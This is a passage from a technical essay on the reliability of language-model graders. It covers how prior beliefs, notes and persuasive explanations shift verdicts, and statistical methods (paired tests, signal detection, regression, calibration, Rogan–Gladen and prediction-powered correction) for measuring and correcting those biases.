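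| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |
| Evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Learned principles | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning prevented the most harm and also lost the most corrections. Whether that is a good trade depends on how reliable the notes are. Suppose the grader is right with probability $a$ on its own and the notes are right with probability $p$, independently of the grader. Let $h$ be the share of correct verdicts that a wrong note overturns and $g$ the share of wrong verdicts that a right note corrects. If a note that agrees with the grader changes nothing, accuracy with the notes is

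$$A' = a - a(1-p)\,h + (1-a)\,p\,g$$

For a grader that is right 80% of the time on its own, the measured rates give:

| Notes that are right | No remedy | One-line warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| 90% | 84.0% | 81.8% |

The warning helps by more than three points when the notes are worthless, but hurts by about two when they come from a real expert who is right 90% of the time. The expert's note is right and the grader wrong on 18% of tasks, while the grader is right and the note wrong on 8%, so a grader that ignores the note when they disagree chooses the answer that is less likely to be right. The experiments on anchoring don't measure this harm. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only incorrect earlier labels, although the real classifier was right about half the time.

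Brown and colleagues want a grader to change its verdict only when its own investigation confirms the note. They classify about a third of the corrections as cases where the note prompted a check that the grader had skipped. A third of the 30% correction rate is 10%, and with the one-line warning the grader still corrected 12% of its errors. So with the warning, the grader may still have made most of the well-founded corrections and mainly lost those where it had just deferred to a note that happened to be right. The published rates don't separate the two kinds of correction.

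Even when the note is reliable, a developer who plans to combine the grader's verdict with the expert's has good reason to want a grade the note hasn't influenced. If the grader has already deferred to the expert, its verdict adds nothing, and the developer counts the same opinion twice. The simplest solution is to leave the note out of the prompt, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend for earlier scores that have no bearing on the grade. A developer who also wants the benefit of the note can record a first verdict without it, then show the grader the note and ask for specific evidence for any change.

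Beliefs from training are harder to deal with because nobody can leave them out of the prompt. A grader with an answer key should try to disregard them. Without a key, it makes more sense to ask the grader to check its belief against a source.

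## Measuring how far a belief moves a grade

Suppose a grader gives an essay against vaccination 4 out of 10. The essay may be poor, the grader may mark every essay harshly, and the grader's belief that vaccines are safe may also have lowered the grade. We can't separate these explanations using this grade or an average over many such essays, because essays that defend false claims may really be worse.

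### Paired tests

A paired test compares two grades that should be equal unless belief matters. The researcher takes two versions of an item that deserve the same grade, one that agrees with the grader's belief and one that contradicts it. If $s_i^{+}$ and $s_i^{-}$ are the grades for the two versions of item $i$, the estimated effect of belief over $n$ pairs is

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^{+} - s_i^{-}\right)$$

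The quality of the item and the grader's general severity affect both grades equally, so the subtraction removes them.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the grades that essays deserve have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the random noise in a single grade has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If a researcher compares 100 essays the grader agrees with and 100 unrelated essays it disagrees with, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2(2^2+0.5^2)/100}$, or 0.29 points. With 100 pairs, it is $\sqrt{2(0.5^2)/100}$, or 0.07 points. The unpaired comparison would need 17 times as many essays to be as precise.

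If the grader only accepts or rejects, the useful pairs are those where its two verdicts differ. Suppose that out of 200 pairs, it accepts only the version it agrees with in 30 and only the other version in 10. If belief made no difference, a split at least that uneven among those 40 pairs would happen about 0.2% of the time.

Researchers have kept quality fixed in several ways. Lee and colleagues kept the question and candidate answers the same but changed the answer key. Zahraei and colleagues compared claims with their negations, and essays that had the same structure but different conclusions. With the imaginary Soriel Anvik, they kept the text the same and trained the grader to change its belief. This avoids the need for two equally good texts, but training can change more than one belief.

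### Finding out what the grader believes

A pair is informative only if the researcher knows which version the grader believes. Asking the grader works best before the grading and in a separate conversation, because a grader that has just stated an answer may grade differently, as GPT-4o did in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment.

The researcher should also record how strong the belief is. If the grader gives a claim probability $p$, its log-odds are

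$$B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$B$ is 0 for a claim the grader is unsure about, 2.2 for one it gives a 90% probability of being true, and 4.6 at 99%. Averaging over several wordings of the question reduces the influence of any one of them. If belief causes the difference in grades, the difference should be close to zero where $B$ is close to zero and grow as the belief gets stronger. The stated probabilities don't have to be well calibrated for this test, as long as higher ones go with stronger beliefs.

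Lee and colleagues ran indirect versions of this test by comparing famous names with obscure ones and stable facts with fast-changing ones. They used page views and rates of change as stand-ins for the strength of the grader's belief.

### What else can differ within a pair

Two versions rarely differ only in whether the grader believes them. A random false key, such as Joyce John II for a World Cup goalkeeper, is also strange, so a grader might reject it as a likely error without having any belief about the right answer. A researcher could check for this by adding equally strange keys to questions the grader cannot answer. If the grader overrides those as well, strangeness explains at least part of the effect.

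A preference for certain wording can also look like an effect of belief. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests of harmful claims and misinformation, the negated version was the one models had been trained to accept, so a model that preferred negated or cautious sentences would also have shown a gap. A test can separate the two effects by also including claims whose positive version the grader believes, such as "Whales are mammals". If belief adds $\beta$ points and negation adds $\omega$, the believed version leads by $\beta+\omega$ when it is negated and by $\beta-\omega$ when it is positive. The average of the two gaps is $\beta$.

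The effect of a familiar name can also be mistaken for the effect of a belief. The famous names in the swapped-key experiment might have affected the graders for reasons other than the facts the graders knew. Researchers could reduce this problem by replacing each answer with one whose page gets about as many views.

Pairs in which one version really is better are also useful. Soumik included some in *Judging the Judges*, a study of whether graders favour long answers. When one answer was an expanded version of the other, Llama and two Gemini models preferred the longer one, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter. Soumik then cut some answers short, leaving them incomplete. All the graders usually preferred the complete answer, with accuracies from 88% to 100%, so length alone did not explain their preferences on the first set. A test of belief could similarly include pairs of arguments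 for the same conclusion, one of them flawed. A grader that gives both the same score may be ignoring the argument.

### Signal detection

When a grader accepts fewer correct answers, it may have become stricter, or it may have become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present, separates these two changes.

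For grading against a key, the hit rate $H$ is the share of matching answers that the grader accepts, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of non-matching answers that it accepts. The theory assumes that each answer gives the grader an impression of how well it matches, and that the grader accepts the answer if this impression exceeds a threshold. The impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for matching answers and one for the rest. The distance between the curves is the sensitivity, $d'$, and the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint is the criterion, $c$:

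$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so $z(50\%)=0$ and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. A grader whose verdicts are unrelated to the match has a $d'$ of 0. A positive $c$ means a grader leans towards rejection.

For GPT-4o with the original keys on NQ-Open, $H$ is 0.945 and $F$ is 0.015, so $z(H)=1.60$ and $z(F)=-2.17$. These give a $d'$ of 3.77 and a $c$ of 0.29. The table shows the same calculation with random false keys and for two other graders from Lee and colleagues' experiment.

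| Grader | Key | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 94.5% | 1.5% | 3.77 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | Swapped | 26.8% | 8.3% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | Original | 99.7% | 3.6% | 4.55 | −0.47 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | Swapped | 96.2% | 29.3% | 2.32 | −0.61 |
| GPT-5 | Original | 99.7% | 2.9% | 4.64 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5 | Swapped | 98.7% | 7.4% | 3.67 | −0.39 |

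With the false keys, GPT-4o became much stricter and much worse at separating matching answers from the rest. Qwen-3-4B-think lost about half its sensitivity, but its criterion hardly moved. GPT-5 lost almost a full unit of $d'$ even though its accuracy fell by only 2.8 points. When rates are near 100%, a few verdicts can change $d'$ a lot. A hit rate of 99.7% means three misses in 1,000, and with only one miss, GPT-5's original $d'$ would have been 4.99.

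A grader can detect the match and still have a low $d'$. In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o detected the match but graded according to its belief.

We can estimate how much each of the two mattered. With the original key, the matching answer is also the one the grader is likely to believe. With the swapped key, the grader's belief favours the answer that does not match. Let $m$ be the effect of the match and $b$ the effect of belief in the candidate answer. If the effects simply add up, then

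$$d'_{\text{original}} = m + b, \qquad d'_{\text{swapped}} = m - b$$

For GPT-4o, this gives $m=2.27$ and $b=1.50$, so belief counted about two thirds as much as the match. For Qwen-3-4B-think, $m=3.43$ and $b=1.11$, and for GPT-5, $m=4.16$ and $b=0.49$. On SciQ, GPT-4o's $d'$ with random false keys was −0.02, which means belief and the match had about equal weight. Qwen-2.5-72B's was −0.81, so belief outweighed the match.

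GPT-4o's higher $c$ is a separate effect. When it disbelieved the key, it became less willing to accept either candidate.

These estimates assume that belief has the same effect under both keys and that the grader believes the original answers. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o's own answer differed from the original key on about a third of the questions, so its $b$ would probably be larger on questions where it was sure of the original answer.

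### Plausible explanations and multimodal graders

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, applied signal detection to models that grade answers to questions about images. Fourteen models received an image, a question and a candidate answer, but no answer key. The researchers varied only the explanation accompanying each answer. The main set had 96 wrong and 84 right answers to questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to mislead models.

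The three kinds of explanation were a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning that a model had produced along with the answer, and an argument written with one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery or threats. The table shows averages over the 14 graders.

| | No explanation | Plain | Step by step | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
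| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| Change in $c$ | – | −0.39 | −0.45 | −0.39 |

The explanations made the graders more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike, and the criterion moved towards acceptance in 12 of the 14 models. The average $d'$ rose by 0.04 to 0.09, with confidence intervals that included zero. The models differed, with $d'$ rising for about half of them and falling for the others.

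Most of this change did not show up in accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points on average. The graders accepted more wrong answers, but they also accepted more right ones, which offset many of those errors. Gemma 3-27B became more accurate, although it rejected fewer wrong answers.

As a control, vague text that could accompany any answer made the graders slightly stricter, raising $c$ by 0.08. In a second control, an explanation borrowed from a different question raised $c$ by 0.95. So the graders were responding to support for the particular answer, not just to the extra text. With vague text, graders accepted 10% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect", which shows how often verdicts change for other reasons. With a plausible explanation, they accepted 36% to 39%.

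The study is about persuasion by the prompt, but one part tests it against prior belief. On 70 easy questions, the graders could give the right answer themselves 93.2% of the time. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. A correct belief therefore protected them fairly well, but not completely, against accepting a wrong answer. This set contained no right answers, so it cannot show whether the explanations changed the graders' sensitivity or only their criterion.

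Cai and colleagues recommend reporting results for right and wrong answers separately, along with $d'$ and $c$. The same advice would suit tests of how beliefs affect grades.

### A regression with a term for belief

Signal detection works best with two kinds of answer and a yes-or-no verdict, but many evaluations have several graders, a ten-point scale and questions of varying difficulty. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose analysing such evaluations with a Bayesian regression, which estimates the influences on a score together and gives a range of probable values for each.

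Their model assumes that every answer has a position $\varphi$ on a continuous hidden scale. For an evaluation with several graders and questions, it is

$$\varphi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{system}} + \beta_{\text{item}} + \beta_{\text{grader, item}}$$

The grader term measures how generous a grader is overall, and the system term measures how good the tested model's answers are. The item term is high for questions on which all the tested models score well. The last term is high when one grader gives unusually high scores on a particular question.

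Cut-points $\theta_j$ then divide the hidden scale into scores:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score}\le j)}{P(\text{score}>j)} = \theta_j - \varphi$$

The cut-points need not be evenly spaced, so the model can allow for a rubric in which moving from 9 to 10 is harder than moving from 5 to 6.

The paper has no term for belief, but its treatment of length suggests how to add one. To test whether graders prefer longer answers, Dubois and colleagues multiply the difference in length by a coefficient that can vary from grader to grader. A belief term could work in the same way. Let $B_{ga}$ be 1 if answer $a$ agrees with grader $g$'s belief, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if the grader has no view. The regression becomes

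$$\varphi' = \varphi + \gamma_g B_{ga}, \qquad \gamma_g \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_\gamma, \sigma_\gamma^2)$$

Here $\gamma_g$ is the effect of belief on grader $g$, $\mu_\gamma$ is the average effect and $\sigma_\gamma$ measures how much graders differ. Suppose $\gamma_g$ is 1 and grader $g$ would pass an answer half the time if it had no view. It would pass the answer 73% of the time if it believed the answer and 27% of the time if it believed the opposite. A researcher could compare the regression with and without the belief term on data left out of the fitting, as Dubois and colleagues do for their other terms.

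The term is useful only if belief varies separately from correctness in the data. If every grader believes the same true answers, $B$ is nearly identical to correctness, and the regression cannot separate bias from a deserved high mark. Paired versions that share an item term solve this, because belief varies between them while quality stays the same. Graders with different beliefs also help, and these can include humans if the researcher asks for their beliefs as well.

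The grader–item terms could also help locate false beliefs, because a grader with a false belief about one question may have an unusually low or high term for that question. If these terms shrink after the researcher adds $B$, belief probably explains them. The estimates can need a lot of data, though. In one of the paper's examples, about graders that favour their own model family, the ranges for the key terms still overlapped. All the paper's examples use simulated scores, so they show how the method works but don't measure how biased real graders are.

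Two related methods also leave out belief. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a type of model from educational testing to test whether a grader's scoring is unreliable or only differs from people's. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measure how much of a grader's overall verdict its rubric explains, which they call schematic adherence. Low adherence could mean that something outside the rubric, such as a belief, affected the verdict, but high adherence doesn't rule out belief, because a grader whose beliefs conflict with an essay's conclusion may also mark down its clarity and organisation.

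### What agreement statistics miss

Most developers check a grader by measuring how often it agrees with people, but they can't tell the cause of low agreement from that figure alone. In one of Dubois and colleagues' simulations, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure for any number of graders, was below zero, which normally indicates severe disagreement. This happened because the human graders were more generous than the models. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers corrected for each grader's average generosity.

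A high figure can be just as misleading if a bias affects only a few items. Suppose a test has 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers. On 40 of the correct ones, the key contradicts what most models believe. Two invented graders make the same number of mistakes:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected, no conflict (of 460) | 28 | 2 |
| Correct answers rejected, conflict (of 40) | 2 | 28 |
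| Incorrect answers accepted (of 500) | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement with the true verdicts | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Conflict answers marked correctly | 95% | 30% |

Grader B overrides the key on most of the conflicts, but both graders have the same agreement and kappa. These measures depend only on the totals for each kind of verdict, not on which answers the grader got wrong. Sensitivity, specificity, $d'$ and $c$ would also be identical if calculated over the whole test.

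The difference would matter on a test that deliberately contradicts common knowledge. If all 500 correct answers involved a conflict and Grader B rejected them at the same rate, it would reject 350. Its agreement would drop to 64% and its kappa to 0.28, while Grader A's agreement would stay at about 96%.

### Google's audit guidance

Google's guidance on auditing model graders, published in October 2026, has three parts: checking that a grader gives the same output the same score each time, comparing its scores with those of human experts, and using more than one grader (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*).

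The repeat test would reveal an ambiguous rubric or a grader that is guessing, but not a firm belief, because the grader would repeat its mistakes. When Han and colleagues had solar-cell answers regraded, the grader mostly repeated its mistakes.

To compare a grader with people, Google recommends statistics such as kappa that correct for chance, because a lenient grader can look accurate when most answers are good. For example, the graders in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* recognised over 96% of correct feedback on students' programs but caught under 25% of incorrect feedback. If nine tenths of the feedback were correct, a grader with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the true verdicts 89% of the time, but its kappa would be only 0.25. Someone following Google's guidance would notice that grader's leniency but would pass Grader B, whose kappa is 0.92.

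The third part includes giving each criterion to a separate grader, so that an impression of one quality doesn't affect the score for another. This could help with essays, because a grader that only marks organisation has less reason to consider whether the conclusion is true. Its belief about the conclusion might still affect the mark, as models' beliefs did when they were told to judge rhetoric alone.

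Google also suggests running at least two models and comparing their assessments. Disagreement would reveal a belief that only one of them holds, but the comparison would miss a belief they share because it would lead them to agree. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to graders whose outputs are highly correlated. This makes a panel's verdict less overconfident, but it can't correct a mistake that every grader makes.

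Other advice for developers has a similar gap. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, also from Google, recommends refining a grader's prompt until its verdicts consistently match human ones, then testing it on new inputs. This works for belief conflicts only if the examples include some, and a random sample of 100 answers from the invented test above would include about four such conflicts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), on a testing tool from RAND, lists concerns including sensitivity to the prompt, a preference for long answers and self-preference, but not conflicts with prior belief.

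A developer could ask the grader for its own answers first, then report its grading accuracy separately on the items where those answers differ from the key. If there are too few such items, the developer can swap the keys on about a hundred ordinary questions. The developer then knows the right verdicts from how the test was built, so nobody has to label the answers by hand.

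## Grader confidence, and correcting the scores a grader gives

A grader can output a confidence score with each verdict, and a developer can have a person check the verdicts with low scores. But a grader that fails an answer because its prior beliefs strongly contradict the answer key will probably report high confidence, so this check would miss the error. Developers therefore also need a way to correct the overall score.

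### Where the confidence figure comes from

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes three ways to estimate a model's confidence: from the confidence stated in its output, from how often repeated runs agree, and from the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs.

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it, but the answer may carry little information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

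The second method reads the model's probabilities for its next token (a word, digit or part of a word). *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model complete a number that begins "0." and averages the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. Researchers got Qwen's ratings of philosophical arguments in much the same way. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the two methods on multiple-choice questions. In African languages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities. In English, the two gaps were about equal. The comparison might come out differently when models grade instead of answering questions.

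The third method runs the grader several times on the same answer. If the grader accepts the answer in eight of ten runs, its confidence is 80%. This shows when the grader is unsure but misses confident mistakes, because the grader will usually repeat them, as it did on Han and colleagues' solar-cell answers.

### Scoring confidence

A grader is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level. To check this, researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and plot the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. The resulting reliability curve follows the diagonal if the grader is calibrated and falls below it if the grader is overconfident.

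The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of verdicts $n_m$ in each of the $M$ bins. The Brier score skips the bins and compares each confidence $p_i$ with the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

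Suppose a grader gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 28 right. Its accuracy is 80% in the first bin and 70% in the second, so both bins are 10 points off and the ECE is 0.10. The Brier score is 0.19. The grader's average confidence (78%) is close to its overall accuracy (76%) because it is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second.

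Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every verdict. Identical confidences would be useless for finding the bad verdicts. The Brier score is harder to game because a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probability for each item.

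Both measures depend on labels for which answers were right, and errors in those labels can reverse a comparison. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* compared models' stated confidence with the same confidence after researchers adjusted it using earlier answers. When a program labelled answers by exact match with the key, the adjusted confidence had a Brier score that was better by 0.239. With human labels on the same 141 answers, its score was worse by 0.103.

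The program had rejected 42% of the correct answers, which favoured whichever version gave those answers lower confidence. For example, one correct answer had a stated confidence of 100% and an adjusted confidence of 72%. The squared errors are 0 and 0.08 if the answer is labelled correct, but 1 and 0.52 if it is labelled incorrect. On new questions, the difference under human labels shrank to 0.017 and was not statistically significant. A language model that rejects correct answers it disbelieves could distort such a comparison in the same way.

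### How well calibrated graders are

Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

The most detailed recent measurements of graders come from Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* They tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. The researchers gave each model two responses to a question, and it returned the probability that each was better. They then added something that should not change the verdict, such as an invented citation or a note that most people preferred one response. In one test, they instead broke the better response's reasoning,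 which should have changed the verdict.

The table gives accuracy and ECE on 439 varied questions. The last column shows the percentage of prompts that produced the wrong reaction to such a change, beyond what chance would explain, averaged over twelve tests.

| Grader | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong reactions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 75% | 0.07 | 11.7 |
| Perplexity Decider | 75% | 0.07 | 11.2 |
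| Jev 1.13 | 78% | 0.08 | 10.9 |
| Tev1 4B | 66% | 0.09 | 11.7 |
| Kev 4B | 65% | 0.10 | 13.4 |
| Clef | 75% | 0.18 | 11.8 |
| Clef Flash | 65% | 0.21 | 10.6 |
| Solar Decide | 67% | 0.25 | 7.8 |

Better-calibrated graders were not less biased. Solar Decide's average confidence was 90% and its accuracy was 67%, yet it had the fewest wrong reactions. That low figure is uncertain because the model changed about a tenth of its verdicts when given the same prompt twice.

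Calibration also depended on the questions. On a second set, where the better response was easy to identify, Kev was right 99% of the time but had an ECE of 0.20. With accuracy that high, nearly all of that error must be underconfidence.

For most cues, low confidence was a useful warning that a grader might change its verdict. The graders changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with less than 60% confidence, and 3% of those they had given with more than 90%. The exceptions were an emotional tone and a citation attached to the better response, which overturned even confident verdicts. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone cut a typical grader's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

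None of these cues is a factual belief, but a calibration check could miss the effect of a belief just as easily. Suppose a grader reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 verdicts. It gets 864 of 900 ordinary items right, and 36 of 100 items where it firmly believes the answer key is wrong. Its overall accuracy is therefore 90%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though it is right on only 36% of the items where it disagrees with the key. The more answer keys a grader agrees with, the less its errors on the others affect the average.

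### The Martingale Score

A prior belief can also distort the reasoning a grader does before its verdict. Suppose a reasoner gives a claim a probability of 70% and expects that thinking it over will raise this to 80%. Then it already has reason to say 80%. A rational reasoner may change its mind by a lot, but it cannot predict the direction from its current belief:

$$E[\,b_{\text{after}} \mid b_{\text{before}}\,] = b_{\text{before}}$$

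Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use it to measure how far models entrench their first opinions. They fit a line to many changes of belief:

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon$$

The slope $M$, called the Martingale Score, is zero for a rational reasoner and positive for one whose beliefs drift further in the direction they already leaned. With $M = 0.1$ and $\beta_0 = -0.05$, a belief of 80% rises to 83% on average, and a belief of 20% falls to 17%. Calculating $M$ does not require knowing which claims are true.

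He et al. tested six models on forecasting questions, on disputed opinions from an online forum, and on whether a conference should accept a research paper, which is a grading task. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. When models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These averages are per step, so the drift can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning.

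A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference. Across all the tests, the average score was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with none. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, no score differed significantly from zero, but scores for debates about papers were often clearly positive.

A positive score can come from a model starting out too cautious rather than from entrenchment. Suppose 85% of the claims that a model rates at 70% are true. Good reasoning should then raise those ratings on average, which makes the score positive. But if models were only correcting their caution, higher scores should go with better forecasts, and He and colleagues found that they went with worse forecasts, as measured by Brier scores. They could not establish the same link for papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

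A more serious limitation is that the Martingale Score cannot detect beliefs so firm that the grader never revises them. Such a grader has no changes to predict, so its score is exactly zero. A developer could still use the score to find graders whose reasoning inflates their first impressions.

### Correcting for a known error rate

You can correct a grader's total even if you can't tell which of its verdicts are wrong. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues, who did not run the swapped-key experiment, recommend it for model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

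Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that are really correct. A grader with sensitivity $q_1$ (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity $q_0$ (the share of incorrect answers it rejects) will on average accept a share $p$:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a system is right on 70% of a benchmark's items. On 90% of the items the grader has no quarrel with the key, and it has a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 98.5%. On the remaining 10% it disbelieves the key, and the figures are 26.8% and 91.7%. These are the rates that Lee and colleagues measured for GPT-4o with original and randomly swapped keys. The observed score is

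$$0.9\,(0.7\times0.945 + 0.3\times0.015) + 0.1\,(0.7\times0.268 + 0.3\times0.083) = 0.6207$$

or about 62.1%. A developer who measured the error rates on ordinary items would correct this to

$$\frac{0.6207 + 0.985 - 1}{0.945 + 0.985 - 1} = 0.651$$

The correction recovers only 3 of the missing 8 points. To recover the rest, the developer has to measure the error rates on conflict items too. Over all items, the grader's sensitivity is 87.7% and its specificity 97.8%, and with these rates the formula gives 70%.

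The size of the problem depends on the keys and the grader. With believable false keys, GPT-4o's rates on the conflict items would be 71.2% and 96.6%, and the ordinary correction would give 68.3%. With GPT-5's rates for random swaps, the same correction would give 70.1%.

### Error rates that change from system to system

The overall rates of 87.7% and 97.8% are correct for this system, but they may be wrong for the next one. Suppose a second system is also right on 70% of the items but shares the grader's beliefs, so it matches the key on 76% of the ordinary items and 16% of the conflict items. The grader gives it a raw score of 66.1%. Adjusting that score with the overall rates gives 74.7%, so the second system appears to lead the first by almost 5 points even though they are equally accurate.

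In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows how badly this can go wrong with real models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the grader. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points. The third column gives the lead after correcting both models' scores with the same error rates, and the last gives the lead under prediction-powered inference, a method that needs human labels for each model.

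| Subject | True lead | Raw grades | Shared error rates | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, the correction made a wrong result much worse. The formula divides by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, so a small $J$ magnifies any error in the rates. Mistral Large's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. When Fiedler measured the rates separately for each model, the estimated lead was −0.2 points, but the 95% interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8.

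Fiedler did not investigate why Gemma's answers were so much harder for the grader to judge, and a shared belief is only one possible reason. Whatever the cause, the recommendation is to report $J$ for each system, compare the values before reusing any error rates, and make weaker claims if $J$ is low or differs between systems.

### Small samples of human labels

A grader's error rates usually come from people who mark a sample of the answers. Those marks already give an estimate of the score, so it may not be worth using the grader at all. For example, suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, on a test where half of the answers are correct. With 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. If people marked 200 random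 answers without the grader, the margin would be 7 points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates how accurate a grader must be to be worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even with unlimited graded answers. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' responses, none of the seven graders tested was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

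Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same labels more efficiently. It starts from the human average and adjusts it according to how the grader's scores on the labelled sample compare with its scores on everything else:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar s_{\text{all}} - \bar s_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average human mark and $\bar s$ the average grade. Suppose people mark 100 random answers and find 71 correct, while the grader accepts 64 of the same answers and 62% of all the answers on the test. The sample was slightly easier than the test by the grader's standard, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is $71 + (62 - 64) = 69\%$. A later version, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is useless, $\lambda$ approaches zero and the estimate depends only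 on the human marks.

This method works even if the developer doesn't know why the grader errs. A random sample includes conflict items about as often as the full set does, so the adjustment accounts for them automatically. In the worked example with 1,000 items, labelling 100 would give a standard error of about 3.3 points, compared with 4.6 using the human labels alone. If the developer knows which items involve a conflict, labelling 25 of those and 75 others, then weighting the two groups correctly, would reduce the standard error to about 2.8 points.

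But the labelled answers must be representative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the system's accuracy differs between the labelled sample and the test, while the Rogan–Gladen formula still works as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. If the share of conflict items differs between the two sets, both methods can fail. Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that earlier results do not influence which items people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where they do.

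*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) adapts it to very small samples. Arawjo's software, evalstats, accepts as few as 15 human labels, and one demonstration uses 25 labels for 80 items. If 10% of items have conflicts, a random sample of 25 labels has a 7% chance of containing none. The correction would then miss the problem, and the interval might look reassuringly narrow.

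Arawjo also warns that high agreement with people does not justify using raw grades. In simulations, the risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because such a grader makes little random error, so a small bias towards one system easily produces a statistically significant difference.

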